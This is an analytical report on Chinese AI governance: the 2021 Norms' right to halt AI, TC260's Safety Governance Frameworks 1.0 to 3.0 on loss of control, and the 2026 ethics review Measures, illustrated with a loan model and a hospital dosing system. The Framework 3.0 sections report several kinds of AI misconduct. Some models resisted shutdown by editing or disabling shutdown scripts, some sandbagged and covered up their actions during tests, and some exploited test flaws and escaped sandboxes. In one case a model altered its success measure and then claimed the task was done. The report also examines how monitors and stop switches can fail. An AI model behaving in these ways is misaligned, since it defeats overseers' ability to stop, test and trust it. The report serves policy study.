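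The Norms contain no rule on who may restart a paused system or what they must check first. If a bank suspends its loan model because the scores look strange, for example, it needs to settle both questions before switching the model on again.

These rights were new in 2021. In the 2019 Principles, the committee had only asked for controllable systems, and the closest thing to a personal right of control was people's choice over their own data. Since the Norms are not binding, a customer stuck in an automated phone menu could not go to court over Article 3(4).

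It is also unclear who holds the rights. The committee gave them all to 人类, "humans" or "humankind", a word that can cover one customer, a company's engineers or the whole species. A customer can leave a chat with a bot, but could hardly have a right to suspend a bot that millions of others are using. The article is easier to understand as a mixture of three kinds of control, held by different people.

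### Control by users, operators and humanity

User control is a person's ability to refuse an AI service or leave it. It depends on Article 3(4), Article 16 (leaving the AI mode) and Article 19 (not using AI at all). A bank that followed these articles would let a loan applicant ask for a human officer. But few applicants will ask if the officer takes three weeks and the model takes three minutes. The Norms mention alternatives to AI only for vulnerable and special groups, and only "as needed", so most customers have no clear claim to one. Ethics reviewers have since begun to look at user control too.

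Operator control is the ability of the people who run a system to intervene in it. The right to halt a system fits operators best, and Articles 12, 17 and 22 support it with provisions on controllable design, emergency plans and trained staff. Operators can also intervene without stopping the whole system, by overruling one decision, removing some of the system's permissions or returning to an earlier version. Their choices affect everyone the system serves, including customers who were happy with it.

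Humanity's control is the ability of people in general to direct and stop very capable AI. The closing words of Article 3(4) are broad enough to include it. Article 8, on early warning, and the last of the 2019 Principles, on more advanced AI, are also relevant. None of these clauses describes how people would keep control of a system that could plan or hack better than they can.

| Kind of control | Who exercises it | Main clauses in the 2021 Norms | Example |
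|---|---|---|---|
| User control | Anyone who deals with an AI system | Article 3(4), choosing and leaving; Article 16, a simple way out; Article 19, respect for people who do not use AI | An applicant asks for a loan officer instead of the model |
| Operator control | The organisations that supply or run the system | Article 3(4), halting; Article 12, controllable design; Article 17, emergency plans; Article 22, emergency skills | Risk staff overrule a score or switch the model off |
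| Humanity's control | Developers, governments and international bodies | Article 3(4), AI "always" under human control; Article 8, monitoring and early warning | Engineers can still stop a very capable model that tries to avoid shutdown |

An organisation can provide one kind of control without the others. For example, the bank could let every applicant refuse the model but have no staff who know how to shut it down.

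AI agents blur the line between users and operators. Someone who lets an agent book and pay for flights may be the only person watching what it does. In May 2026, the CAC and other departments issued agent guidelines that cover both roles, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Under the guidelines, users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions, and developers should get better at detecting, interrupting and blocking improper behaviour and at recovering from it.

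### Loss of control in Framework 1.0

Chinese officials began to treat humanity's control over AI as a separate problem in September 2024. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) listed a risk of AI "becoming uncontrollable in the future". Such an AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from humans. The Straits Times describes this as the first explicit loss-of-control scenario in a Chinese AI safety framework.

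Most items on that list would make a system harder to stop. A system with copies on other computers can keep running after its operators switch off the original, and one with its own money or computing power no longer depends on them. Self-awareness is different because a program can copy itself without any inner experience. A developer who waited for signs of consciousness could therefore miss the danger.

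The committee placed the scenario last among the "ethical risks", after discrimination and disruption of the social order, and proposed little to prevent it. The technical measures for ethical risks were to filter training data and check outputs for discrimination, and to equip AI in key sectors with efficient emergency controls. Those sectors included government, critical infrastructure and areas that directly affect public safety or health. Emergency controls would help if an AI system in a power station failed, but they would do much less about an experimental model that copied itself out of a laboratory, since the laboratory might not be in a key sector.

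In a more relevant management proposal, the committee called for registering AI systems once their computing and reasoning capacities passed a certain threshold, and for requiring safety protection throughout their life. That could cover a powerful model before anyone used it in a hospital or a bank. However, the committee did not give a number for the threshold.

### What Framework 2.0 added

A year later, Framework 2.0 made loss of control more prominent. TC260 kept the scenario but added a cause. AI might make a sudden and unexpected "leap" in intelligence, then acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) quotes the passage. TC260 placed the scenario in a new category of "derivative" risks, which covers AI's wider effects on society, such as job losses and the strain on electricity and water.

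If AI capability rises suddenly, safeguards introduced gradually may come too late. A developer who tests a model once a year would miss an advance between tests, and staff would have little time to learn how the new system behaves. This possibility is a reason to have controls ready before anyone needs them.

The committee also added a fifth governance principle, on trustworthy application and preventing loss of control, to the four it had set out in 2024. An appendix on trustworthy AI explains the principle in more detail, and Sheehan and Singer point out that human control comes first there. Under the appendix, developers should build human control into the critical stages of an AI system so that people keep "the final decision-making authority". The appendix also covers value alignment, or making a system's goals match human values.

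A bank can comply on paper with a rule requiring a final human decision, whether or not the human has time to review each case. Suppose a loan officer has to approve every refusal an AI model recommends. The officer can read each file if there are ten refusals a day, but with 500 in an eight-hour day, the officer has less than a minute for each one and will probably approve nearly all of them.

For extreme situations, TC260 suggested "circuit breakers" and "one-click control". An AI circuit breaker would halt a system when some measurement crosses a limit, without waiting for a person, much as an electrical breaker cuts the current when it gets too high. With one-click control, a person makes the decision and carries it out with a single command. The guidance for developers also includes a way to roll a system back to an earlier version, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded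 AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

Any limit chosen for a circuit breaker involves a trade-off. Suppose the bank's model handles 100 similar applications an hour and normally refuses 20% of them. The number of refusals varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 4. If the breaker trips at more than 32 refusals, three standard deviations above the average, it will trip by chance in only about one hour in 600. It will also catch a sudden failure that makes the model refuse half of all applicants. But if a fault raises the refusal rate from 20% to 25%, the breaker will trip in fewer than one hour in 20, and many people may lose loans before anyone notices. A lower limit would catch the fault sooner but cause more false alarms.

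### Grading risk by intelligence, use and scale

Framework 1.0 contained only the general idea of grading AI systems. In Framework 2.0, TC260 set out five levels of risk: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The level depends on how intelligent a system is, where people use it and how widely they use it, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Stricter safety measures can then apply to riskier systems.

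The result depends heavily on how a regulator combines these factors. Suppose it scores each from 1 to 5. A modestly intelligent loan model that works in a sensitive field and assesses millions of applicants might score 2, 4 and 4. A highly capable experimental agent used by ten researchers in a laboratory might score 5, 1 and 1. The loan model rates as riskier if the regulator averages the scores, at 3.3 against 2.3, but the agent does if it takes the highest score, at 5 against 4. The average works reasonably well for everyday harm, which grows with the number of people affected. The highest score seems safer for loss of control, because a very capable system could be dangerous before it has any customers.

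TC260 wanted regulators in each sector to adapt the grades to their own field. This works for a loan model, which a financial regulator already supervises. But an experimental agent might have no obvious sector regulator, so someone would have to take responsibility for it.

TC260 sought drafters for a formal grading standard in 2025, but it is unclear whether the standard is finished. In September 2026 the committee was still presenting its grading principles as an appendix to the framework.

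### How experts read Framework 2.0

Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called the new version a "major leap" in governance. In a commentary on the CAC's website, he wrote that the main aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology who specialises in cybersecurity, thought the discussion of extreme risks was one of the most important changes. In his view, it brought existential risks into Chinese policy, including AI that evolves uncontrollable behaviour and weapons of mass destruction developed with AI.

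Both men somewhat overstate how much was new. TC260 had already included power-seeking AI and the misuse of AI to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons in Framework 1.0. The larger change was that preventing loss of control became a general principle, with some controls attached. Wang's commentary shows how the CAC wanted people to read the text, but it isn't independent evidence of the framework's importance, because the CAC guided the work and published the commentary.

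Sheehan and Singer are more cautious. They see the greater attention to loss of control as an attempt to think ahead about large-scale risks, but they do not expect it to displace political content as the main concern. The framework covers nearly thirty risks, and they say how the Party ranks them is an open question. In October 2025 they judged that China gave more weight to developing AI than to its risks, and that its system for evaluating the most advanced models lagged behind the US system.

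Sheehan and Singer also discuss whether TC260 wrote mainly for foreigners. If it did, the passages on human control would be better evidence of China's diplomacy than of its plans. Some evidence supports this reading, since TC260 published an official English translation and presented the first version as a way to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative. But it released Framework 2.0 at a domestic cybersecurity event, not at the UN meetings a week later, and the first version had already led to Chinese standards. Sheehan and Singer conclude that the main audience was domestic. Their argument is convincing for the framework as a whole but weaker for loss of control, because the finished standards they mention are about labelling AI-generated content.

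### Framework 3.0 and AI agents

TC260 released Framework 3.0 on 14 September 2026. It drafted the text with the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, a technical centre of the CAC, research institutes and companies, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The committee kept the principle on preventing loss of control and gave it a more immediate target, agents that behave in uncontrolled ways. In TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the principle calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. It ends by stating that AI should always remain under human control, in exactly the same Chinese words as Article 3(4) of the 2021 Norms. Xi Jinping had made the same demand at the World AI Conference in Shanghai two months before the framework's release.

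In 2024 and 2025 the committee described loss of control as a possible future risk. The biggest change came in 2026, when it listed several kinds of uncontrolled behaviour among the existing safety risks of AI models, alongside false statements and weak safeguards. A model may take permissions or outside resources without authorisation, get around security measures, deceive its testers, hide its abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

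TC260 supports this with cases reported by the industry:

- Some models kept working after a user told them to shut down, by changing or disabling the shutdown script.
- Some recognised that they were in a test, then deliberately performed worse or covered up what they had done to get a better evaluation.
- Some exploited flaws in a test environment to raise their scores, broke out of it and entered real outside systems.

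The committee concludes that such behaviour makes AI harder to control and interrupt, and safety tests harder to trust. In this passage it does not name the models or say how often they behaved this way, so the cases show only that such failures are possible.

In the preface, the committee also discusses recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build the next version. It writes that AI already shows signs of speeding up its own development this way, and that people need to watch whether the pace and direction will exceed their foresight and control. This is one way the "leap" in Framework 2.0 could happen.

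| | Framework 1.0 (2024) | Framework 2.0 (2025) | Framework 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle on loss of control | None | Added as the fifth principle | Kept, with a focus on agents |
| Place among the risks | Ethical risks | Derivative risks to society | Derivative risks; related behaviour also appears among model risks |
| How it might arise | Fast progress in AI | A sudden leap in intelligence | Agents that break rules; AI that improves itself |
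| Grading of risk | General idea | Five levels, three factors | Three factors, with measures to match the grade |

The longest of the three appendices to Framework 3.0 covers how to manage the risks of AI agents. Wen Yuheng, an associate professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that although the framework is voluntary, regulators may use it as a benchmark.

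Some rules on agents may soon be binding. In July 2026 the Standardization Administration approved a plan to draft a mandatory national standard on basic safety requirements for agent applications. 网信产业动态周报 (2026), a weekly bulletin from a Chinese research centre on industrial cybersecurity, calls it the world's first mandatory national standard on agent safety. If the standard requires suppliers to let people interrupt an agent, this form of human control would become a legal requirement.

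In Framework 3.0, TC260 still describes innovation as the "first priority". CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. They take loss of control seriously enough to plan for it, but this does not mean they want to slow AI down.

### Is a stop function enough?

A stop function is useful only if people notice the problem in time, someone has the authority to act, the command works, and the system has not already spread elsewhere. If the first three conditions each held 90% of the time, independently of one another, all three would hold together only about 73% of the time (0.9³).

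The problem is becoming harder to notice. Ma Xingjun, a researcher at Fudan University who studies AI that improves itself, found that a model sometimes changed the measure of success and then reported the task as finished. *当AI开始自己升级自己，人类如何握住方向盘？* (张, 2026) also describes Ma's concern that AI can now produce code and reports too long and complicated for people to review. People then have to ask the AI about its own work, without knowing whether they can trust the answer.

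If the loan model could edit its own refusal figures, the circuit breaker would never trip, however carefully the bank had chosen the limit. The bank would therefore need to collect the figures with separate software that the model cannot access.

Rare failures are another difficulty. Ma says researchers usually solve the 9,999 ordinary cases in 10,000, but the remaining one can have serious consequences. If one task in 10,000 went badly wrong, a company whose agents carried out a million tasks a day would have about 100 such failures daily. A monitor that caught all of them, but also raised a false alarm on 1% of the normal tasks, would produce about 10,100 alarms a day. The staff checking these alarms would find it hard to stay alert, because only one in 101 would be real.

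An AI agent can also act faster than people can intervene. If it takes ten actions a second, it can take 1,200 in the two minutes a person might need to read an alarm and respond. Automatic breakers would respond faster, but using them gives another machine part of the decision to stop. People can keep meaningful control by setting the limits beforehand and deciding whether to restart the agent.

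The stop command may also fail, as the shutdown cases in Framework 3.0 show. Those models could reach the script that was supposed to stop them. Engineers can make this less likely by placing the switch outside the system, for example by letting staff cut off its computing power or cancel its passwords from a separate account. But this protection depends on the system staying inside its boundaries. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. In August, a Chinese model, Kimi K3, got around the restrictions of an isolated test environment (a sandbox) at the UK's AI Security Institute.

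郑 (2026), in *防范AI“失控”，中美如何合作*, warns against reading too much into such incidents. The commentary separates what has happened from how likely it is to happen again in ordinary use and what governments should do about it. Models have broken out of tests, but that does not prove that AI in general is out of control, and Zheng does not think it justifies a halt to all research. The distinction is sensible, but the incidents do show that some safeguards have already failed, which is enough reason to doubt a plan that relies on a single off switch.

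Open-weight models are even harder to stop. Their developers publish the weights (the model's parameters), so anyone with enough hardware can run a copy. Moonshot released Kimi K3 this way in July. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can shut it down for everyone, but the developer of an open model cannot switch off copies that people have downloaded or make those people install a fix.

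TC260 acknowledges part of this problem in Framework 3.0, noting that people can remove or weaken the safeguards of open models and that developers cannot update every copy. It also criticises closed models because outsiders cannot easily check their rules and users cannot adjust them. Open models therefore give users and independent researchers more control, but nobody can stop every copy. The three kinds of control in Article 3(4) can conflict here, and the 2021 Norms offer no way to choose between them.

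Some Chinese experts want safeguards that work before anyone needs to stop a system. In *从二阶防控到四阶规避*, a Central Party School paper, 翁 (2025) compares a possible AI disaster to Chernobyl and recommends safety thresholds, worst-case planning and backup systems. Xue Lan, who chaired the committee that wrote the 2021 Norms, suggests technical red lines for AI, similar to international rules on nuclear non-proliferation. In 第一财经's *AI狂飙，如何踩住“刹车”？* (2026), he discusses the danger that self-improving AI could reach a point where people can no longer control it. A right to halt a system "at any time" would be of little use after that point, so a red line would have to apply earlier, for example to the kinds of self-improvement a developer may try.

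China does not yet have all the reliable tests that red lines and thresholds require. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology support centre, said in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that the country urgently needs regular professional testing for poisoned training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. Until such testing is routine, a company may first learn that its controls do not work when it tries to use them.

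## How does an AI ethics review work?

An AI ethics review takes place before a project starts and is based on the developer's written application. The rules are in the 2026 Measures. Under Article 35, the general review measures of 2023 fill any gaps, so some important details, such as how many votes a project needs, appear only in the 2023 text.

### From the 2022 Opinions to the 2026 Measures

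The starting point is the Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics of 20 March 2022 (the 2022 Opinions). They aimed to improve China's system of science and technology ethics, govern it better and prevent ethical risks, according to 深圳市卫生健康委员会's *《医学人工智能治理综合评价指标体系》解读*, a city health commission's explanation of its indicators for medical AI. The 2022 Opinions brought AI under the same policy as other sciences, but organisations would have found them hard to apply. *企业或需自设伦理委员会*, by the lawyers 顾, 尤 and colleagues (2023), describes them and similar texts as broad guidance with few workable rules.

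The 2023 measures set out the procedure for ethics reviews in every field of science, from animal experiments to algorithms. According to *《科技伦理审查办法(试行)》的解读与实施思考* (周, 孙 and 周, 2024), their main innovations include a list of riskier activities and a second review of those activities by experts. In AGORA's translation, *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023), the list has seven entries. Four are about biology and medicine, such as growing animals from embryos that contain human stem cells, and three are about AI.

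In August 2025, MIIT and ten other bodies published a draft of separate measures for AI, which CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026) translates. They changed it in several ways before issuing the final text:

| Subject | Draft, August 2025 | Final text, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Title | "Management services" | "Review and services" |
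| Who must have a committee | Organisations with the "necessary prerequisites" | Organisations that Article 4 of the 2023 measures covers |
| Review criteria | Five, with none on privacy | Six, with separate ones for human well-being and privacy |
| Risk assessment by the developer | Risks from intended use, misuse and abuse | Risks from the expected use, plus monitoring, early-warning and emergency plans |
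| Service centres | No ban on reviewing and re-examining the same project | A centre cannot do both for the same project |
| Laws named for penalties | Science and Technology Progress Law | That law and three on cybersecurity, data security and personal information |

Most of these changes make the rules stricter. Under the draft, for example, a company could have argued that it lacked the prerequisites for a committee. The main exception is the change to the risk assessment. Under the draft, a developer of voice-cloning software would have had to assess how fraudsters might use it, but now the developer only has to assess its expected use. A committee can still ask about misuse, but the rules don't require the developer to address it in the application.

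The issuers also changed. The Ministry of Education joined, while the culture ministry and the financial regulator, both named on the draft, did not sign the final version.

Sources give different dates for the 2026 Measures because the departments signed them before publishing them. The official notice is dated 20 March, but the departments released it on 2 April, according to GMT8 Press' *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments*. Under Article 37, the Measures took effect on the day of issue, which is 20 March in the Chinese text reprinted by 中国科学院物理研究所, a physics institute. They were therefore in force for 13 days before the public could read them.

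A similar gap occurred in 2023, when ministries signed the general measures on 7 September and published them on 8 October, according to MOST's notice. Those measures did not take effect until 1 December, which left organisations almost eight weeks to prepare. The 2026 Measures have no such period and no special rule for projects that had already begun.

### Who needs a committee, and when a service centre can act instead

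Article 2 covers AI research and development in China that may pose risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. CADE's *China introduces trial ethics rules for AI research and development* lists "human rights" among the things at risk, but the Chinese phrase, 人的尊严, means "human dignity".

Under Article 9, universities, research institutes, healthcare providers and companies that work on AI are responsible for their own reviews. They must set up a committee in line with Article 4 of the 2023 measures, which requires one only where research enters ethically sensitive areas. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, which translates the Measures in full, misses this limit in its introduction and applies the duty to every organisation that develops AI. Neither set of measures defines "sensitive", so a cautious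 company might set up a committee anyway.

A committee must have at least seven members, including both men and women, people from outside the organisation, and experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. Members serve terms of up to five years and can serve again. The organisation must provide staff, offices and money, and take effective measures to let the committee work independently.

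A service centre is a specialised body that a provincial authority or national ministry sets up within an existing organisation. It reviews a project if the developer's organisation has no committee or the committee isn't capable of reviewing it. People who develop AI outside any organisation must also use a service centre. Service centres matter most for start-ups, which may have fewer than seven employees.

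The centres can also provide training and advice. They are part of the "services" in the title of the Measures, along with technical standards, risk monitoring, certification and support for small companies. MIIT says these services are needed because many AI companies lack the tools and standards to manage ethical risks. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, developers released version 2.0 of one such tool, 一鉴, an AI agent that helps with ethics reviews, according to 央视新闻's *伦理协同规则 中国人工智能治理走在最前沿* (2026). It can now review AI projects, mainly in medicine.

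### The application and the meeting

Suppose a city hospital wants to develop software that sets the doses of blood-pressure drugs in intensive care. The software would read a patient's monitors and adjust the drip by itself, and a doctor or nurse could step in. Under Article 12, the head of the project has to submit three things to the hospital's committee:

- A project plan. It covers the aims, funding, staff, algorithms, sources of data, test methods, expected products and the people who will use them.
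- A risk assessment, with plans to monitor, prevent and respond to the risks.
- A signed promise to follow the rules on AI ethics and research integrity.

The committee first decides whether to accept the application. If documents are missing, it must list all of them at once, so that repeated requests don't delay the project. It then chooses the general, simplified or emergency procedure, depending on how likely and serious the risks are and how urgent the project is.

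Under the general procedure, at least five members must attend a meeting. They can invite outside experts, who advise but cannot vote. The 2026 Measures do not specify a majority, so the 2023 rule applies, which requires two-thirds of the members present to agree. If five attend, four must vote in favour.

### The six criteria

Article 15 lists six matters for reviewers to examine:

| Criterion | What reviewers examine | A question for the hospital |
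|---|---|---|
| Human well-being | Scientific and social value, and whether the benefits justify the risks | Would patients do better than they do now? |
| Fairness and justice | The choice of training data, the design of the system, and measures against bias and "algorithmic exploitation" | Do the training records include enough elderly patients? |
| Controllability and trustworthiness | Robustness, users' power to intervene, and plans for monitoring and emergencies | Can a nurse override a dose? |
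| Transparency and explainability | What the developer discloses about purpose, logic and risks, and technical means of explaining outputs | Can a doctor see which readings led to a dose? |
| Accountability and traceability | Logs of data, algorithms, models and systems, and the qualifications of staff | Can engineers reconstruct last month's doses? |
| Privacy | Protection of data during collection, storage, processing and use | Who can open the patient records used in training? |

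"Algorithmic exploitation" (算法压榨) usually refers to software that puts excessive pressure on workers, for example by giving delivery riders impossible deadlines. In its introduction, Geopolitechs mentions compulsory human override functions for ride-hailing and food-delivery systems, although no article of the Measures requires them. A committee could recommend an override under the fairness criterion, but a delivery company would not breach the Measures simply by lacking one.

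The criterion on controllability and trustworthiness has three parts. Reviewers first check whether the developer can make a system robust enough to cope with "open environments, extreme situations, and interfering factors", in Geopolitechs' translation. For the hospital, an open environment includes patients unlike those in its records. A sudden haemorrhage is an extreme situation, and a loose sensor is an interfering factor. The hospital could test all three in simulation before using the software to treat anyone.

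Reviewers also check whether users can "control, guide, and intervene in the basic operation" of a system. The Chinese wording can also mean that users must have the basic functions they need to control, guide and intervene. Under either reading, a visible override button meets the criterion better than a setting that only an engineer can reach. Unlike the 2021 Norms, the criterion does not mention halting a system, though stopping the software is surely one way to intervene. The hospital's "users" are probably its doctors and nurses, since an unconscious patient cannot control the system.

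Finally, reviewers check whether the developer has plans for continuous monitoring and for emergencies. The August 2025 draft was stricter: it required developers to be able to take timely remedial action. Reviewers can check a plan more easily than an ability, but a plan is weaker evidence of safety. The committee could get stronger evidence by asking the hospital to rehearse its plan.

None of the criteria has a threshold, so the committee has to decide for itself how many dosing errors are too many, and another hospital's committee could decide differently about the same software. *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines* (Zhu, 2026) reports that Wei Yiming, who chairs an expert committee on ethics in industry and information technology, wants researchers to turn abstract principles into measurable indicators. *凝聚跨学科力量 服务国家科技伦理治理* (刘, 2026) reports a similar view from the scholar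 Jiang Xiaojuan, who spoke in November 2026 at the founding of a national society for science and technology ethics. In her view, ethical demands come with principles but no specific yardsticks, which makes them hard to carry out.

### Decisions, appeals and follow-up

Under Article 16, a committee has 30 calendar days after accepting an application to approve the project, send it back for revision or refuse it. It can extend the deadline in complex cases if it specifies the new date. Geopolitechs translates the second option as "approval after modification", but the Chinese, 修改后再审, means "review again after revision". A developer who receives this decision must make the changes and return to the committee before the project can be approved.

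A developer who disagrees with a review decision has three working days to appeal to the committee or service centre that made it. If the grounds are sufficient, that body must make a new decision within seven working days. The Measures provide no appeal to anyone else. Three days is very short for a team that wants to run another test to support its case.

The review continues after approval. The project leader must report changes in risk, and the committee must review the project again, generally at least every 12 months. The committee checks whether the developer has followed the plan and carried out the safety measures, and it can suspend or end the project. Organisations working together on a project can recognise each other's reviews.

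A simplified procedure covers projects whose risks are no greater than those of daily life, small changes that do not raise an approved plan's risks relative to its benefits, and follow-up reviews where nothing important has changed. Two members can carry out the review. If either has doubts, if they disagree, or if they want to refuse approval, the case moves to the general procedure.

The emergency procedure is for events such as epidemics or disasters. The committee should generally finish its review within 72 hours, or within 36 hours if experts must re-examine the project afterwards. The 2023 measures forbid using an emergency as an excuse to lower standards or skip review.

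### Expert re-examination

Three kinds of AI project need expert re-examination, a second review that the government organises:

- human-machine systems that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health
- algorithms, applications and systems that can mobilise the public or influence its opinions
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations with risks to safety or health.

These are the three AI entries from the 2023 list, almost unchanged. MIIT and MOST can update the list as technology develops. A bank's loan model would probably not be on it, since a wrong refusal costs the applicant money but does not usually endanger anyone's health. The hospital's dosing software belongs to the last group.

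The committee or service centre reviews the project first. If the project passes, the developer's organisation applies for re-examination. Centrally owned state companies and institutions directly under central bodies apply to the relevant national ministry, and all other organisations apply to the provincial authority in charge of AI ethics. The authority then sets up a panel of at least five experts, including specialists in ethics and law. Nobody from the original committee can take part, and the experts must declare any interest in the project.

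The panel examines the committee's opinion rather than repeating the full review. It considers whether the opinion complies with the law and ethical requirements and properly assesses the risks and safeguards. The panel can question the committee and the developers. It can only approve or disapprove, and two-thirds of all its experts must agree on the result. The authority has 30 days to reply. The committee then makes the final decision based on the panel's opinion. It must also follow up these projects more often, generally at least every six months. A major change in risk requires a new review and re-examination.

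Under Article 26, a listed project may be exempt from re-examination if it already falls under registration, filing or approval rules for areas such as synthetic media, recommendation algorithms or generative AI. Those rules must also make ethical compliance a condition of approval or part of supervision. In its explanation, MIIT presents the exemption as a way to reduce the burden on companies.

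The exemption could cover many projects in the second group on the list. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) explains that providers of recommendation and synthetic-media services that can influence public opinion or mobilise society must already file their algorithms with the regulator. The two descriptions are so similar that a video platform developing a new recommendation system could often avoid the second review. A university that builds a similar system only for research offers no public service, so it would have no filing to rely on and would still need the panel's approval.

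A project exempt under Article 26 still needs the first review, because the article removes only the re-examination. Geopolitechs writes that companies must submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm, but the Measures contain no such duty. Under Article 26, supervision under the filing rules can instead exempt a company from the re-examination.

### A hospital's review, step by step

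The dates below are invented, but the time limits come from the 2026 Measures and the 2023 measures. The hospital belongs to a city, so it deals with its provincial authority.

| Date | Step | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The committee accepts the application | Decision due by 31 March |
| 22 March | Six members meet and send the plan back, because it does not cover a failed sensor | The hospital can appeal until 25 March |
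| 12 April | The committee accepts a revised plan, in which the software sounds an alarm and hands over to a nurse | Decision due by 12 May, if a new 30-day period begins |
| 26 April | The committee passes the project | None for the next application |
| 10 May | The provincial authority receives the request for re-examination | Reply due by 9 June |
| 4 June | The panel approves | None for the committee's final decision |
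| 11 June | The committee gives final approval, and development can start | The hospital must register the project nationally by 11 July |
| By 11 December | First follow-up review | Generally every six months |
| By 31 March 2028 | The hospital reports on the project and on its committee's work in 2027 | Once a year |

The process takes 102 days in this case, but could have taken about two months without the revision. The Measures set no explicit deadline for reviewing a revised plan, so a committee that kept finding faults could delay the project for much longer.

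A first plan like this one could easily fail on controllability. If a sensor slips and shows a false drop in blood pressure, the software may raise the dose unnecessarily. An override button is little help if the nurse is with another patient. In the revised plan, the software detects unlikely readings and calls for help. The committee could ask how often this detection failed in tests.

The committee also needs members who can judge such answers. Liu Junrong of Guangzhou Medical University says committees vary in their ability to review and should hire independent consultants where they lack an expert (张, 2026, *AI与伦理*). If the hospital tests the software on patients, the committee must also examine the consent forms and the plans to compensate anyone injured.

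The follow-up reviews matter because the software's use may change. Suppose the hospital decides in January 2028 to use the software for children as well. Children need different doses, and the training data may include very few of them. This would probably count as a major change in risk, so the hospital would need a new review and a new panel.

The hospital could try to avoid the panel by adding a button for a nurse to confirm each dose. The Measures don't define "highly autonomous", and under the 2023 measures the committee decides whether a project is on the list, so it might conclude that the software was no longer highly autonomous. That conclusion would be reasonable only if the nurse had time to check each dose.

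The hospital might also claim the exemption in Article 26, because the article can cover approval systems in other areas, such as medical devices. It would need to show that ethical compliance was part of the device approval.

### Penalties

The Measures contain no fines of their own. Article 32 has authorities punish violations under the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law, the Science and Technology Progress Law and other rules. The consequences therefore depend on what else the developer did wrong. If the hospital trained its software on patient records it had no right to use, authorities could act under the Personal Information Protection Law. If it protected the records properly but skipped the review, they would have to rely mainly on the Science and Technology Progress Law.

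The 2023 measures are more specific about violations. AGORA's translation lists obtaining approval by fraud, starting without approval, going beyond what the committee approved and obstructing a review. Committee members can also be punished for helping to falsify documents, showing favouritism or neglecting their duties. Anyone who causes damage may have to pay compensation, and crimes go to the criminal courts.

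The developer's organisation investigates a violation first. If the organisation or its leaders are under suspicion, the body above it takes over, or the provincial science department if it has no such body. For a state-funded project, the government body that manages the funding investigates.

### Do developers review themselves?

The committee may not be independent, because the developer's employer appoints it, pays for it and may profit from the project. The employer is also the first to judge whether a project needs a review. A committee that refused a profitable product could expect pressure from management, and its members may want their terms renewed.

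The Measures require the committee to have outside members and people with a conflict of interest to withdraw. The organisation must safeguard the committee's independence, register the committee with a national platform within 30 days of creating it, and report on the committee's work every year. Under the 2023 measures, anyone can report a violation to the organisation or the authorities.

These safeguards are weaker than they appear. There is no minimum number of outside members, so one is enough, and it is unclear whether that person must attend meetings. Article 14 requires members from the different categories in Article 10, but Article 10 names only fields of expertise and refers to the 2023 measures for the rest. On a lenient reading, five employees could meet without the outsider, and four of them could approve their own employer's project. Committees must publish their rules and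 procedures, but the Measures do not require them to publish their decisions, so outsiders would struggle to notice a committee that approved everything.

Expert re-examination answers the objection much better. The government chooses the panel, the committee's members cannot join it, and a listed project cannot go ahead without the panel's approval. The final text also stops a service centre from re-examining its own work. But these safeguards apply only to listed projects, and the committee helps decide which projects those are. For other projects, a single committee member may be the only outsider who sees the application before approval.

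There is still a case for internal committees. They know the project and can talk to its engineers every week, and universities in many countries use similar committees for medical research. Having a government panel review every AI project would be slow and expensive. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the committees but require an outside member at every meeting and let the authorities re-examine a random sample of unlisted projects. The Measures provide for neither change, though provinces and ministries can add more detailed rules under Article 34.

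### The 2026 pilot

MIIT announced a six-month trial of the system on 9 May 2026. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reports that MIIT chose provinces that already host national AI pilot zones, and mentions algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence as growing risks. MLex's *China to start pilot AI-ethics review across key industries in June* (2026) reports that the trial involves companies and research institutions in key industries.

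The most detailed account of the design is SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review*. Each province could nominate one or two cities and had to submit plans by 20 May, only 11 days after the announcement. The pilot ran from 1 June to 30 November, with four main tasks:

- Provinces refine their review rules, and city departments learn to coordinate their work.
- Organisations set up committees, and authorities set up service centres for those without one.
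- Cities review real AI projects, using existing guidelines on AI ethics risks and generative AI.
- Local and national bodies build a network to share information, report risks and give early warning.

Provincial authorities also had to carry out at least three expert re-examinations and use the results to help update the list of riskier activities. Three is enough to show whether the paperwork and deadlines are workable, but too few to show whether panels find dangers that committees miss. If committees missed a serious problem in one project out of ten, three re-examinations would include none of those projects about 73% of the time (0.9³).

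MIIT planned to turn the experience into more than five technical standards, a database of risk cases and new tools for reviewers. The standards cover risk assessment and how to set up a committee, so they may supply some of the detail that Article 15 lacks. Cities also tried certifying companies' systems for managing AI ethics.

MIIT monitored progress every month, and cities have to submit a final report. The best performers receive public recognition, favourable policies and funding. These rewards encourage cities to take part, but also to report success. A city that found its committees too lenient would have to admit it in the report MIIT uses to judge its performance.

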